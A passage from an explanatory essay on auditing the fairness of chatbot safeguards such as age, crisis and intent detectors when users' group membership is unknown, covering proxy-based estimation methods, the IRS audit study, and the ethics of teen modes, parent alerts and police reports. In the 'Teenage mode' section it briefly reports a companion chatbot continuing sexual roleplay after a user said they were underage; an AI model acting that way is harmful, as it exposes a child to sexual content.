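When the safeguard flags B members labelled B more often than those labelled A, the uncorrected gap is only 0.4 percentage points too high, but the correction raises it from 4.2 points to 7. The auditor can't detect this error from the observed rates. Rates of 4.0% and 8.2% for the two labels are consistent with true rates of 4% and 7.8%, as in the table, but they are equally consistent with 3.3% and 10.3% if whatever caused the mislabelling does not affect flagging.

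*Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026) sets out conditions under which a correction of this type is right. Auditors often hold some characteristics constant, such as country or subscription type. Among people who share those characteristics, the imputed probabilities must be right on average, differ from person to person, and give no information about flags beyond what true group membership gives. An auditor whose only proxy is area therefore can't also hold area constant, because everyone in the same area would have the same probability.

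Small errors in the probabilities matter too. If B really makes up 15% of the people labelled A and 65% of those labelled B, a measured gap of 2.4 points corresponds to a true gap of 4.8 points, not 4. Kurbucz derives a limit on this error. The limit is larger when the probabilities vary little between people. Kurbucz recommends reporting it and checking the probabilities on people whose group is known.

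### The range that the data allow

The auditor can also report the full range of possible gaps, an approach called partial identification. In the original case, the safeguard wrongly flagged 48,800 adults, and the auditor doesn't know how many of them belong to B. If none do, A's rate is 48,800 / 780,000, or 6.3%, and B's is zero. If all of them do, B's rate is 48,800 / 220,000, or 22.2%, and A's is zero. The gap could be anything from −6.3 to +22.2 points.

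Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that a range is generally the most an auditor can get from proxies without further assumptions. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision, several gaps fit the data, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help. They also derived the narrowest possible range. Among people with the same proxy value, the number of flags on members of B lies between:

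- **lowest:** the number of flags minus the number of A members, or zero if that is negative
- **highest:** the number of flags or the number of B members, whichever is smaller

Adding up the lowest and highest numbers over all proxy values and dividing by the group sizes gives the range.

In the invented audit, the labels don't narrow the bounds on the gap. Any number of the 35,200 flags among people labelled A, from none to all, could have fallen on the 80,000 B members with that label. The 13,600 flags among people labelled B could also all belong to either group. A proxy helps only where flags outnumber one of the groups. If an area has 10,000 adults, 100 of them in A, and 800 adults are flagged, at least 700 of those flagged must be in B. Few areas will be this informative, because flags are rare.

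Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. When they compared approval rates for each race with those for everyone else, every range contained the true gap but also included zero, and adding income to county barely helped. The ranges were much narrower for an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because the proxies included genetic variants that predict both the right dose and the patient's race. The data clearly showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

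The middle of a wide range can be a poor estimate of the true gap. For the range from −6.3 to +22.2, it is about 8 points, twice the true gap. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness by combining separate incomplete datasets, did find that its ranges always contained the true value and that averaging over the possible values came close to it.

A better way to narrow the range is to make an explicit assumption about how wrong the labels could be. The imputed probabilities in the original case put B's share of the wrongly flagged adults at 27%, but the true share is 36%. An auditor who doesn't know the true share might assume that the probabilities understate it by 0 to 15 points. Under that assumption, if the group totals are right, the gap is between 1.3 and 5.6 points. The auditor can also work out that the finding would be overturned only if B's share of the wrongly flagged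 adults were as low as its share of all adults, 22%, at which point the gap disappears.

In *De-Biasing the Bias*, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for false positive rates, false negative rates and other measures, and applied it to a tool that informs osteoporosis treatment. To bound a false positive rate, the auditor chooses a plausible range for the average error in the group probabilities among adults who were wrongly flagged, and another for adults who were correctly not flagged. The method then gives the lowest and highest rates consistent with those ranges, allowing for sampling error. The result is only as credible as the chosen ranges, so the auditor has to justify them in the report.

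### What a small labelled sample adds

Instead of assuming B's share of the wrongly flagged adults, the auditor could ask some of them which group they belong to. If 1,000 of them, chosen at random, all answered, the auditor would know the share to within about 3 points and the gap to within about 0.8 of a point, with 95% confidence. Asking 1,000 adults chosen from the whole service would leave a margin of nearly 4 points on the gap, because only about 49 of them would have been flagged. However, sampling only the flagged adults requires reliable totals for each group from another source.

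Often the available labels come from people who volunteered or whom the auditor could match to a public record. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found a way to use such labels without relying on them for the size of the gap. The method calculates two estimates from the full data. One is the weighted estimator. The other, the linear estimator, measures how steeply the flag rate rises with the imputed probability of belonging to B. In the invented audit, this is the same as dividing by 0.6. The labelled people are needed only to answer two questions:

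1. Among people with the same imputed probability, does the safeguard flag members of B more often than members of A? If so, the weighted estimate is too low.
2. Among people who truly belong to the same group, does it flag those with a higher probability of belonging to B more often? If so, the linear estimate is too high.

If both answers are yes, the true gap lies between the two estimates. If both relationships are reversed, it still does, but the linear estimate is the lower limit. When the safeguard flags more of the B members labelled B, both answers are yes, and the range of 2.3 to 7.0 points contains the true gap of 3.8. When it flags more of the B members labelled A, the first answer is yes but the second relationship is reversed. Both estimates are then too low, giving a range of 0.3 to 1.0 points when the true gap is 4.2. Without labels, the auditor wouldn't know that this range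 was invalid.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* extends the method to false positive and true positive rates. Its tests used models predicting who would vote in six US states, with 150,000 people per state and race known for only 1,500 of them. The ranges contained the true gap, allowing for sampling error, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues. They nearly always showed which group had the higher rate.

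More than half of the registered voters in those states voted, whereas wrongful flags are rare. A random sample of 1,500 adults from the hypothetical audit would include only about 26 wrongly flagged members of B, too few to answer the second question with much confidence. A provider would need a larger sample, or one with extra flagged users, weighted to correct for their overrepresentation.

### The US tax audits

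The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. Elzayn and colleagues inferred race from first name, surname and neighbourhood for about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated that the audit rate was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others. The overall rate was about half a percent, so Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to face an audit. Kallus and colleagues' assumption-free range was too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

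To answer the two questions, the researchers matched tax records to North Carolina's voter file, which contains self-reported race. They found a unique match for 47% of the records, or about 2.5 million people. The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others with the same imputed probability of being Black, and within each racial group it audited people with a higher imputed probability more often. Both results held after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the US population, and data from six other states gave similar results.

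The method worked less well for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. For this group, the North Carolina data were inconclusive on the second question, and the true gap was slightly larger than the linear estimate, which should have been its upper limit. An auditor therefore has to repeat the check for every subgroup in the report.

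Among people who did claim the credit, the gap was much larger, at about 2 to 2.9 points. The researchers traced much of it to the IRS's focus on wrongly claimed credits in its main programme for these taxpayers. When they simulated targeting the total amount of underreported tax instead, Black claimants faced fewer audits than other claimants. A safeguard provider that finds a gap could run the same kind of test, for example by comparing a crisis detector trained to predict hospital admission with one trained on clinicians' ratings of current distress.

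### BIRDiE and surnames

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gets a single estimate instead of a range by making a different assumption. Its method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. Surname then serves as an instrument, a variable related to the outcome only through the attribute of interest, in this case race.

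Suppose the 800,000 and 200,000 people in the invented audit all lived in one city and had one of two surnames, instead of one of two labels. Members of B make up 10% of the people with the first surname and 70% of those with the second. If surname doesn't matter within a group, the wrongful flag rates for the two surnames, 4.4% and 6.8%, give two equations:

0.9 × (A's rate) + 0.1 × (B's rate) = 4.4%

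0.3 × (A's rate) + 0.7 × (B's rate) = 6.8%

The only solution is 4% and 8%. BIRDiE fits a statistical model to thousands of surnames at once and lets the rates differ between places. This makes it less vulnerable than the simple division to neighbourhood effects, such as the hospital's night shifts, because neighbours are equally exposed to them whatever their surnames.

In North Carolina, the true share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. The weighted estimator gave a difference of 24.1 points. BIRDiE, using the same race probabilities, gave 48.5 points, which cut the error by about 80% but was still about 6 points too low.

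The assumption fails if the decision depends on the name itself. This is a real possibility for a chatbot, because a language model may see the user's name in the account details or the conversation. A provider can test for this with paired prompts. The assumption also fails if a group is too broad. The census category "Asian" includes people with Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese surnames, and if the safeguard makes more mistakes in one of their languages, surname predicts flags within the category. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses data on more specific ethnic groups. *ℓBISG* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting error when labels are based on surname lists, but the formula requires the outcome rate for each surname within each race, which an auditor without race data can't observe.

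### Estimating shares without labelling people

An auditor needs to know how many wrongly flagged adults belong to B, but not which ones. Quantification methods estimate such totals directly. One of the simplest, adjusted count, starts from the share of flagged adults whom the imputation method labels B, which is 27.9% in the original case. Suppose a sample of people with known groups shows that the method gives the label B to 63.6% of true B members and 7.7% of true A members. If *s* is B's true share of the flagged adults, then:

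0.636 × *s* + 0.077 × (1 − *s*) = 0.279

This gives *s* = 36%, which is correct, and so the correct gap of 4 points. But if the safeguard is more likely to flag B members who are labelled B, the same error rates give a share of 47% and a gap of 7 points, even though the true share is 36%. This happens because the method then recognises 81% of the B members among the wrongly flagged adults, not 63.6%. The auditor can correct the calculation by using error rates measured on flagged people.

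*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the labelled sample by the system's decision and estimates the groups' shares separately in each part. The quantification methods it tested outperformed both the thresholded and the weighted estimator under five practical difficulties, including changes in the population after the labelled sample was collected.

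Quantification can also protect privacy. Two of the methods gave precise group estimates but were poor at predicting each person's group, so someone who stole the model would learn little about individuals. The auditor still has to collect and protect the labelled sample. Fabris and colleagues also assume that the auditor works inside the company and can use the same data about users as the system under test. An outside auditor with only surnames and postcodes would have much less information.

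### When the true age, risk or intent is unknown

So far, every user in the invented audit had proved their age. A provider normally doesn't have proof of every user's age, so it must estimate each group's false positive rate before comparing them. To do this, it needs the share of adults among each group's flagged and unflagged accounts.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses how far the observed gap can differ from the true one when outcomes are known only for selected people. Appeals data have this problem because they include only the people who appeal. If wrongly flagged adults in the worse-treated group appeal less often, the data can hide the gap entirely.

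Inviting a random sample of accounts to verify is better because the provider chooses who is in the sample and can count those who don't respond. The IRS similarly audits a random sample of tax returns in detail, because its regular audits find underreported tax only on the returns it chooses to examine. Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 of these random audits to test other ways of choosing returns. But chatbot users can ignore an invitation without losing anything, whereas taxpayers who ignore an audit usually lose the disputed benefit.

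Suppose the provider knows which group each account belongs to and invites 1,000 flagged accounts from group A and 1,000 from group B to verify their age. In A, 800 respond, and in B, 600 do. In both groups, 40% of those who respond prove to be adults. Flags may still be less reliable for one group than the other, because the people who didn't respond could all be minors or all be adults. The adult share of flagged accounts could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 52% in A and from 24% to 64% in B. If the provider doesn't know which group the people who didn't respond belong to, the uncertainty is greater.

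A larger sample with the same response rates wouldn't narrow these ranges. The provider should spend money on raising the response rate. For example, it can offer a larger payment to a random selection of those who didn't respond and use their answers to estimate those of the remaining nonrespondents. Asking for ethnicity in the same session gives the true age and ethnic group of the same person, but the question should be optional and come after verification so that it doesn't put people off.

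Non-response makes estimates of missed minors even less certain. On the service with a million users from the threshold example, the safeguard misses 9,600 minors, about 1.1% of unflagged users. If the provider invited 1,000 unflagged users, 200 didn't respond and 5 of the others proved to be minors, the number of missed minors could be anywhere from about 4,400 to 181,000, depending on how many of the non-respondents were minors.

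To audit a crisis detector, the provider would have to invite a random sample of users to a clinical interview, with help available for anyone in danger. If 0.15% of users are at risk, 10,000 interviews would find about 15 of them. Inviting more users with high scores and weighting the results would be more efficient, but the provider would still have to include users with low scores to find the cases its detector misses.

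For malicious intent, false positives are easier to audit. The intent detector in the threshold example flagged 1,009 users, of whom 1,000 were harmless. The flag rate in each group is therefore almost the same as its false positive rate, and the provider can compare groups without knowing anyone's intentions. It can't estimate the false negative rate this way, because a random sample would contain almost no one planning an attack, and anyone who was would be unlikely to admit it. A more practical test is to run the detector on realistic threats written in different dialects and languages and see which ones it misses.

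### An audit procedure

The cheapest and least intrusive checks come first:

1. Define the error, the groups and the people to be counted, and decide before seeing any results how large a gap would require action.
2. Check that the law allows the audit, including the conditions of Article 4a in the EU, and use paired prompts if they can answer the question without data about anyone's group.
3. Invite random samples of flagged and unflagged users to verify the attribute and state their group, then follow up some of those who don't respond.
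4. Calculate the gap from these samples alone, with its sampling error and the range that non-response allows. Stop here if the answer is clear enough to act on.
5. Otherwise, impute group probabilities for the other users and compare them with the known groups, separately for flagged and unflagged people.
6. Calculate the range of gaps that the data allow without assumptions.
7. Use the labelled sample to check whether the weighted and linear estimates enclose the true gap. Add BIRDiE if surnames and places are available and the safeguard doesn't react to names, or quantification if the labelled sample covers both flagged and unflagged users.
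8. Work out how wrong the main assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.
9. Delete the labels when the law requires it, and repeat the audit after any major change to the model, the threshold or the users.

At a minimum, the audit report should state:

- the error measured, the denominator, the dates, the model version and the threshold
- how many users the audit left out and why, including those without a surname, an address or a usable score
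- how the auditor established the true attribute, with the number of people invited and the response rate among flagged and unflagged users
- where the group labels came from and how often they were wrong among flagged and unflagged users
- each group's estimated rate and the gap, with the sampling error and the assumption-free range
- the assumption behind the main result, the evidence for it and what would overturn it.

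For the original invented audit, the main finding could read: "If the patterns in our labelled sample hold for all users, adults in group B were wrongly flagged 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points more often than adults in group A. Without that assumption, group B's rate could be anywhere from 6.3 points lower to 22.2 points higher than group A's."

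## Judging whether the inference is justified

A provider has to compare inference with the alternatives before asking whether the inference itself is acceptable. Another safeguard might protect people just as well without guessing anything about them. In that case the provider may have no good reason to use inference, even if it is lawful, accurate and equally accurate for every group.

### Six ways to protect users

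The table compares six options, mainly as they apply to age.

| Option | Harm prevented | Data gathered | Who bears the errors | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protect everyone equally** | Reaches every minor | Nothing extra | All adults, who lose some freedom | Nothing to correct, but adults can't opt out |
| **Let users declare their status** | Depends on honesty and self-knowledge | A birth date or a setting | Minors who lie | Easy |
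| **Take an age signal from the device** | Good if a parent has set it | An age bracket | Children whose parents haven't set it | Easy for the parent |
| **Respond to the content, whoever asks** | Good for dangerous requests, poor for slow harm | The current conversation | People with a good reason to ask | Fairly easy, by explaining or rephrasing |
| **Verify** | Good, unless an adult helps the minor | A document, selfie or digital token | Adults without accepted proof | Hard without a document |
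| **Infer** | Reaches people who stay silent, but misses some | Often months of behaviour | Adults who resemble minors, and minors who resemble adults | Fairly easy for age, hard for risk or intent |

Koh (2026), in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, argues for compulsory checks but also reports a proposal by Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore, to make youth safety filters the default for all users. A universal default works well for protections that barely inconvenience adults, such as showing a helpline or stopping a chatbot from claiming to have human feelings, but badly for limits on violent or sexual fiction, which adults may want and can lawfully access.

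Asking users to declare their age or vulnerabilities won't stop a 13-year-old who wants the adult version, but it suits adults who know they are vulnerable. In Britain, people with gambling problems can bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites at once. A chatbot could similarly let someone recovering from an eating disorder switch off diet advice.

In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) rank methods of establishing a user's age. They prefer parental controls on the child's device, then age checks carried out on the device, then digital wallets that prove someone's age without revealing anything else. Their recommendations do not include inferring age from behaviour. They argue that minors can get around both strict and mild measures, for example by using a VPN to make a device appear to be in another country. It is therefore better, in their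 view, to accept slightly less reliable measures that do much less damage to privacy. The VPN argument is weaker for chatbots, because a VPN helps only if the provider applies the safeguard in some countries and not others. Lueks and colleagues also concede that parental controls depend on engaged parents and that device-based measures give Apple and Google more power.

When the concern is a user's vulnerability or intent, responding to the content of the request is often the best option. A chatbot can answer a question about a fatal dose of painkillers cautiously and offer help without deciding who is asking. But this approach can't deal with a risk that becomes visible only over several weeks, and it may lead the chatbot to refuse a nurse because a poisoner could misuse the answer.

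A provider can combine these options. It could give everyone the protections that place little burden on adults, accept an age signal from the device if available, and use inference only to decide whom to ask for better proof of age. Some experts whom Lueks and colleagues cite prefer this limited role for inference.

### The case for inference

The main argument for inference is a duty of care to people who will not or cannot identify themselves. A child who has lied about their age will not correct it, and someone in a suicidal crisis may not recognise it as one. A bartender who notices that a customer is too drunk to drive doesn't wait for the customer to say so, and a company that can notice danger as easily has a similar duty. But the bartender acts on what is in plain view that evening, not on months of the customer's private letters, so the duty supports reacting to the current conversation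 much more clearly than it supports building a profile.

Inference can also spare most people from handing over documents. On the invented service with a million users, the age safeguard flags 116,400 people. Even if all of them had to prove their age, the other 883,600 would not. This matters most to people without such documents. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of US adults and 60% of Americans aged 15 to 19 have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Inference can also continue after sign-up, so it may detect when a parent hands an account to a child.

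A provider that asks fewer users for documents doesn't necessarily collect less data, because it has to analyse everyone's behaviour to decide whom to ask. In an Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues describe, about 16% of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks online activity to guess their age, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print and two thirds for an official ID card. Teenagers also rated activity tracking the least acceptable method, and some said that covert monitoring would undermine their trust in platforms. Respondents might object less to a chatbot company analysing chats it already stores than to tracking across the internet, but a provider still can't assume that its users would prefer this to showing an ID card.

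Inference can also make anonymous use harder. Koh notes that people can use Google's Gemini without an account, whereas Anthropic requires one and disables accounts it judges to belong to minors. A provider that relies on account history has a reason to end anonymous use, which would affect adults who want to ask about an illness without leaving a record.

### Objections and replies

Inference can reveal something a user never chose to disclose. Mainz (2022) argues in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* that drawing a conclusion from legitimately obtained information violates nobody's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys have failed, which Smith did not realise he was revealing. It would be odd to say that Tom wronged Smith just by thinking this. Mainz adds that discrimination resulting from wrongful thoughts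 could violate rights even though the thoughts did not.

This principle is a good reply to the claim that every unwanted inference violates privacy, but it doesn't justify most safeguards, because they act on what they infer. It also requires the provider to have obtained the information legitimately, and a user who asks for help with an essay has not clearly agreed to a lasting assessment of their mental state. Mainz accepts that the principle may not cover information obtained by deception, so a provider that hides what it infers can't rely on the principle with much confidence.

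Users don't always mind being the subject of an inference. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that software had drawn from their chat histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right and they wanted it hidden. The study was small, and people willing to upload their chats to researchers may be unusually relaxed about privacy. It also didn't test how people feel when a company restricts them because of an inference.

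A flag can also carry a stigma. An adult with a learning disability who writes in short, simple sentences may already be used to strangers treating them as a child, and being given the teenage version would repeat the insult. A label such as "suicide risk" could affect how staff read everything else the person writes. A defender of the safeguard can reply that ignoring someone's distress for fear of shaming them implies that distress is shameful. The provider can reduce the stigma by responding within the conversation instead of attaching a lasting label to the account.

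Paternalism is a stronger objection for adults than for children. A competent adult may want to write about suicide, or talk about their own death, without a chatbot steering them to a helpline. But a suicidal crisis is often short, and about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A brief interruption may therefore serve the wishes the person will have once the crisis passes. This justifies offering help, and sometimes delaying access to a method, but not months of restrictions on an adult who has declined the offer.

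The fear of being flagged may stop people from asking for help. In October 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched an app called Radar. It scanned the tweets of people a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber if the wording suggested distress. Those people had not agreed to this and received no notice. Many people who objected had mental health problems themselves. Some feared the app would alert people who were harassing them, and others said they would stop tweeting about their health. The charity suspended Radar after nine days.

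Surveys about school monitoring raise a similar concern. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, 58% of students said they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they knew they might be monitored. The group's 2022 survey found that 29% of LGBTQ+ students said monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. These students were using school accounts, so the effect on private chatbot use could be smaller.

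A provider could reply that some users will tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else, and that doing nothing would fail them. Responding only within the conversation also helps, because users have less to fear from a helpline number than from an email to someone they know. If the provider alerts others, it should say in advance what triggers an alert. Some people will then avoid the subject, but otherwise they would find out only after they had confided.

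Once a provider has an inference, it may also find other uses for it. Monteiro's participants were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using inferences than with the chatbot provider using them. OpenAI's plan to limit weapons information for predicted minors shows how an age prediction can gain new uses, including sensible ones. Deleting scores promptly is worthwhile even if the chats remain. The usual objection is that this protects little because the chats reveal more than the score does, but finding every suicidal user in billions of messages takes work, whereas a table of risk scores can be sorted in a second.

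Correcting a wrong flag often requires the flagged person to give up more data. An adult mistaken for a teenager has to send a selfie or passport to lift the restrictions, while adults whom the system judged correctly send nothing. In the provider's defence, checking everyone would require even more documents, and someone who objects can stay in the teenage version. That defence is reasonable when the restrictions are light, but weak when the adult loses something important or when the people asked for proof come disproportionately from one group. Lueks and colleagues warn of a tiered system in which some people can prove their age privately and others must give up much more data. The provider should offer several kinds of proof, including at least one that doesn't reveal the person's name.

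### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed that companies should have to justify certain inferences before using them at scale. The right would cover "high-risk" inferences, which either threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or are hard to verify but support important decisions. The company would have to explain:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
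2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
3. whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The affected person could challenge the inference afterwards. For an age safeguard, a provider would have to explain why late-night use is fair evidence of age when it might also single out shift workers. It would not be enough to say that users expect such analysis, because Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that a common practice can still be unjustified. They cite as a precedent a German credit-scoring law, no longer in force, that required scientifically sound methods and did not allow predictions based solely on someone's address.

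The right to challenge an inference is weakest for vulnerability and intent, where a mistake can do the most harm. An adult can disprove a wrong age with a passport, but nobody can prove that they were not at risk last night. When someone can't disprove an inference, Wachter and Mittelstadt would let them dispute the evidence or add to it, but the company could keep its opinion, because Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want to take decisions away from companies.

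If Mainz is right that drawing a conclusion from legitimately obtained information violates no privacy right, the proposed right to reasonable inferences must be based on something other than privacy, at least in those cases. It could be based on fair treatment, because people have a strong interest in not losing an account or having to deal with the police over a bad guess, whether or not the guess invaded their privacy.

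Another criticism is that opt-out and deletion rights wrongly make individuals responsible for harm that large systems produce. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, a comment on an article about data brokers, supports this view. A safeguard would have the same problem if its fairness depended on users noticing and contesting its errors. Wachter and Mittelstadt partly avoid this by requiring the company to justify the inference first.

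Mukundan and colleagues develop that requirement further. They want an institution to state the exact claim behind each decision and show that the evidence supports it, in what they call a Validity Case. What happens next depends on the finding:

- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the institution reformulates or withdraws it.
- If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, the institution finds better evidence, narrows the use or holds off.
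- If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may make only that use.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends the use and reconsiders past decisions.

A common mistake is to prove one claim and then act on another that is harder to prove. For example, a detector may recognise conversations that clinicians rate as worrying, but that doesn't show that the user is in danger or that an alert would make them safer. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a benefit which depends on an inference should count only as far as evidence supports the inference. They also place the burden of proof on the institution, so that a flagged person doesn't have to prove that they lack a hidden trait.

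The proposal could delay useful safeguards, since some evidence can come only from using them. Mukundan and colleagues would allow controlled trials but would not let the institution act against people based on disputed claims. For example, a provider could test a crisis detector by using it to offer helplines before using it to alert anyone.

*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the belief, which it calls "everything from everything", that enough data will reveal any sensitive fact. Providers and regulators who overestimate what AI can infer may trust weak scores too much and may give up on privacy protections that still work.

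### Is imputing race for an audit easier to justify?

Imputing race to audit a safeguard is usually easier to justify than inferring an attribute to restrict someone, because the imputed label affects the audit's averages rather than anyone's account. The people classified may also benefit, since the audit could reveal that the safeguard treats them unfairly.

Imputing group labels for an audit still needs a justification. It is unnecessary if volunteers' answers or paired prompts would settle the question. If the possible gaps range from strongly favouring one group to strongly favouring the other, the labels may add little except risk. If the provider does not intend to change the safeguard whatever the audit finds, classifying people has no benefit that could outweigh the intrusion.

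Some people will object to any classification without consent. An Arab American counted as White, for example, might reject the available categories. Minority groups also have good historical reason to distrust promises that officials will use such data only for statistics. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans that helped the army remove them from the West Coast. In 1943, it also gave the Secret Service names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. The neighbourhood counts did harm without naming anyone, so keeping only group totals doesn't fully protect people.

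An audit limited to people who consent could make an unfair safeguard look fair, because the people the safeguard treats worst may be those who most distrust the company and so refuse. This is a strong reason not to require individual consent for every audit, but it doesn't justify secrecy. The provider can announce the audit, consult the affected groups about the categories, let people object, count how many do, and delete the labels afterwards. Where a government is likely to seize the data and use them against a minority, the provider should use only methods that don't require labels for real users, even if the audit is weaker.

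Requiring consent is more practical for audits than for safeguards. Someone who refuses to take part in an audit makes the average slightly less complete, but a 12-year-old who refuses an age check, or an attacker who refuses an intent check, defeats the safeguard. The need to override a refusal is therefore greater for safeguards, which is a reason to infer only when the harm is serious and to keep the response mild when the evidence is weak.

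### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for any safeguard that infers something about a user:

- **Necessity:** would an option that infers less prevent about as much harm?
- **Validity:** does the evidence support the exact claim on which the provider acts?
- **Proportion:** does the expected benefit outweigh the harm, including the harm to people wrongly flagged?
- **Contestability:** can the person challenge the decision in time, without having to prove something unprovable?
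- **Limits on reuse:** who else can use the inference, for what, and for how long?

### Teenage mode

A teenage mode needs an age inference only for restrictions that would take something away from adults, such as limits on sexual or violent roleplay. A provider can offer helplines to all users and have the chatbot be honest with all of them about being a machine. The chatbot should also respond immediately when a user says they are a child, which doesn't require predicting an age. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, one user described a bot that continued a sexual roleplay after the user had said they were underage.

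"This user is under 18" is a clear claim that a provider can check, so the inference can pass the validity test if independent testing shows a low enough error rate. But in tests by Fowler's institute, the safeguard missed hints for seven days, which is a reason to doubt that it works for new accounts. The institute wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. An adults-only service would still need to identify minors, though, and any child it missed would get the adult version, as happens now.

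Wrongly restricting an adult's roleplay for a few days does limited harm, so a flag that is right 60% of the time can be enough to justify it. Losing a companion is more serious. Some users in the study of companion chatbots said age restrictions took away something that helped them cope, and they wanted alternatives and time to adjust. A provider could phase in such restrictions, except those on sexual content, and point the user to other support before cutting off the conversation.

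The appeal must work for adults without documents. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on age assurance for children and found that these publications rarely identify who is responsible when a system wrongly excludes a child, or what the child can do about it. The platform, the verification company and the regulator each control part of the process, so a user may not know whom to ask. The company that imposes the restriction should handle the whole complaint, even if another company made the mistake.

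With these conditions, and a ban on using the score for advertising, a teenage mode based on inferred age is justified as a light default. Inference alone isn't enough to keep minors out of an erotic service, where failing to identify a minor does more harm and verification protects them better.

### A suicide alert to a parent

A provider should first try less intrusive responses, such as asking whether the teenager is in danger now, offering a crisis line and helping them tell an adult they trust. An alert is necessary if the danger seems immediate and these steps have not worked. Letting the teenager name a trusted adult in advance, as ChatGPT's adult users can, would often protect them just as well with less risk.

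The alert depends on three claims: that the teenager expressed suicidal intent, that they are in danger now, and that this parent will help. An explicit message is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second, but it may be no evidence for the third. A high detection rate doesn't show that the parent will help either, and for the 14-year-old with an abusive father, the alert would be disproportionate.

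Appealing an alert after it reaches a parent is nearly useless, because the parent can't forget it. The teenager should hear about the alert before it goes out and have a chance to explain why telling a parent isn't safe. Some teenagers will use that chance to talk their way out of a needed alert, so a trained person has to judge the answer and be able to contact someone other than the parent. If a life is in immediate danger, the reviewer shouldn't wait for a reply. The alert should include only what the parent needs to help, because a transcript could also reveal the teenager's sexuality. The provider should not pass the flag to a school or an insurer.

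Under these conditions, an alert is justified if it is based on an explicit statement and a human review, but not if it is based only on a score built from late hours, sad topics and past chats.

### A report to police

A report to police can pass the necessity test only if someone faces serious violence and a milder step, such as ending the chat or closing the account, would leave them in danger. Closing the account alone may leave people in danger, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

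Validity is the hardest test here because most people who write about killing don't intend to kill. Mukundan and colleagues warn institutions not to treat uncertainty as proof of an adverse trait. Where the evidence fits several explanations, they would ask whether the same action is right under all of them. A clarifying question is reasonable whether the user is a novelist or an attacker, but a visit from armed officers is not. Reviewers therefore need evidence that makes the innocent explanations unlikely, such as a real target combined with a weapon or preparations outside the chat, but they shouldn't also require a planned date.

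Later arrests are poor evidence that a provider was right to report users to the police, because arrests depend partly on whom the police investigate. If a provider reports more users from one group, police will probably arrest more of them, and a detector trained on those arrests would learn to report that group even more. The provider should ask independent reviewers to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, including decisions not to report.

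Reporting a user to the police could save several lives if the inference is correct, but it could also do grave harm. In the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the people killed had a known mental illness. A police visit may therefore be more dangerous for a disturbed but harmless user than for the average user.

A provider usually can't let a user contest a report to the police in advance without revealing the investigation. To compensate, it needs to have a second reviewer assess the case without knowing the first one's decision, notify the user later when that is safe, and promptly send the police a correction if the report proves wrong. The provider also can't control what officers do with mentions of drugs or immigration status in a chat, so it should send only the passages that bear on the threat.

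A score for malicious intent can justify having a trained person read a conversation, but a report needs specific evidence that would persuade a careful reader who had never seen the score.
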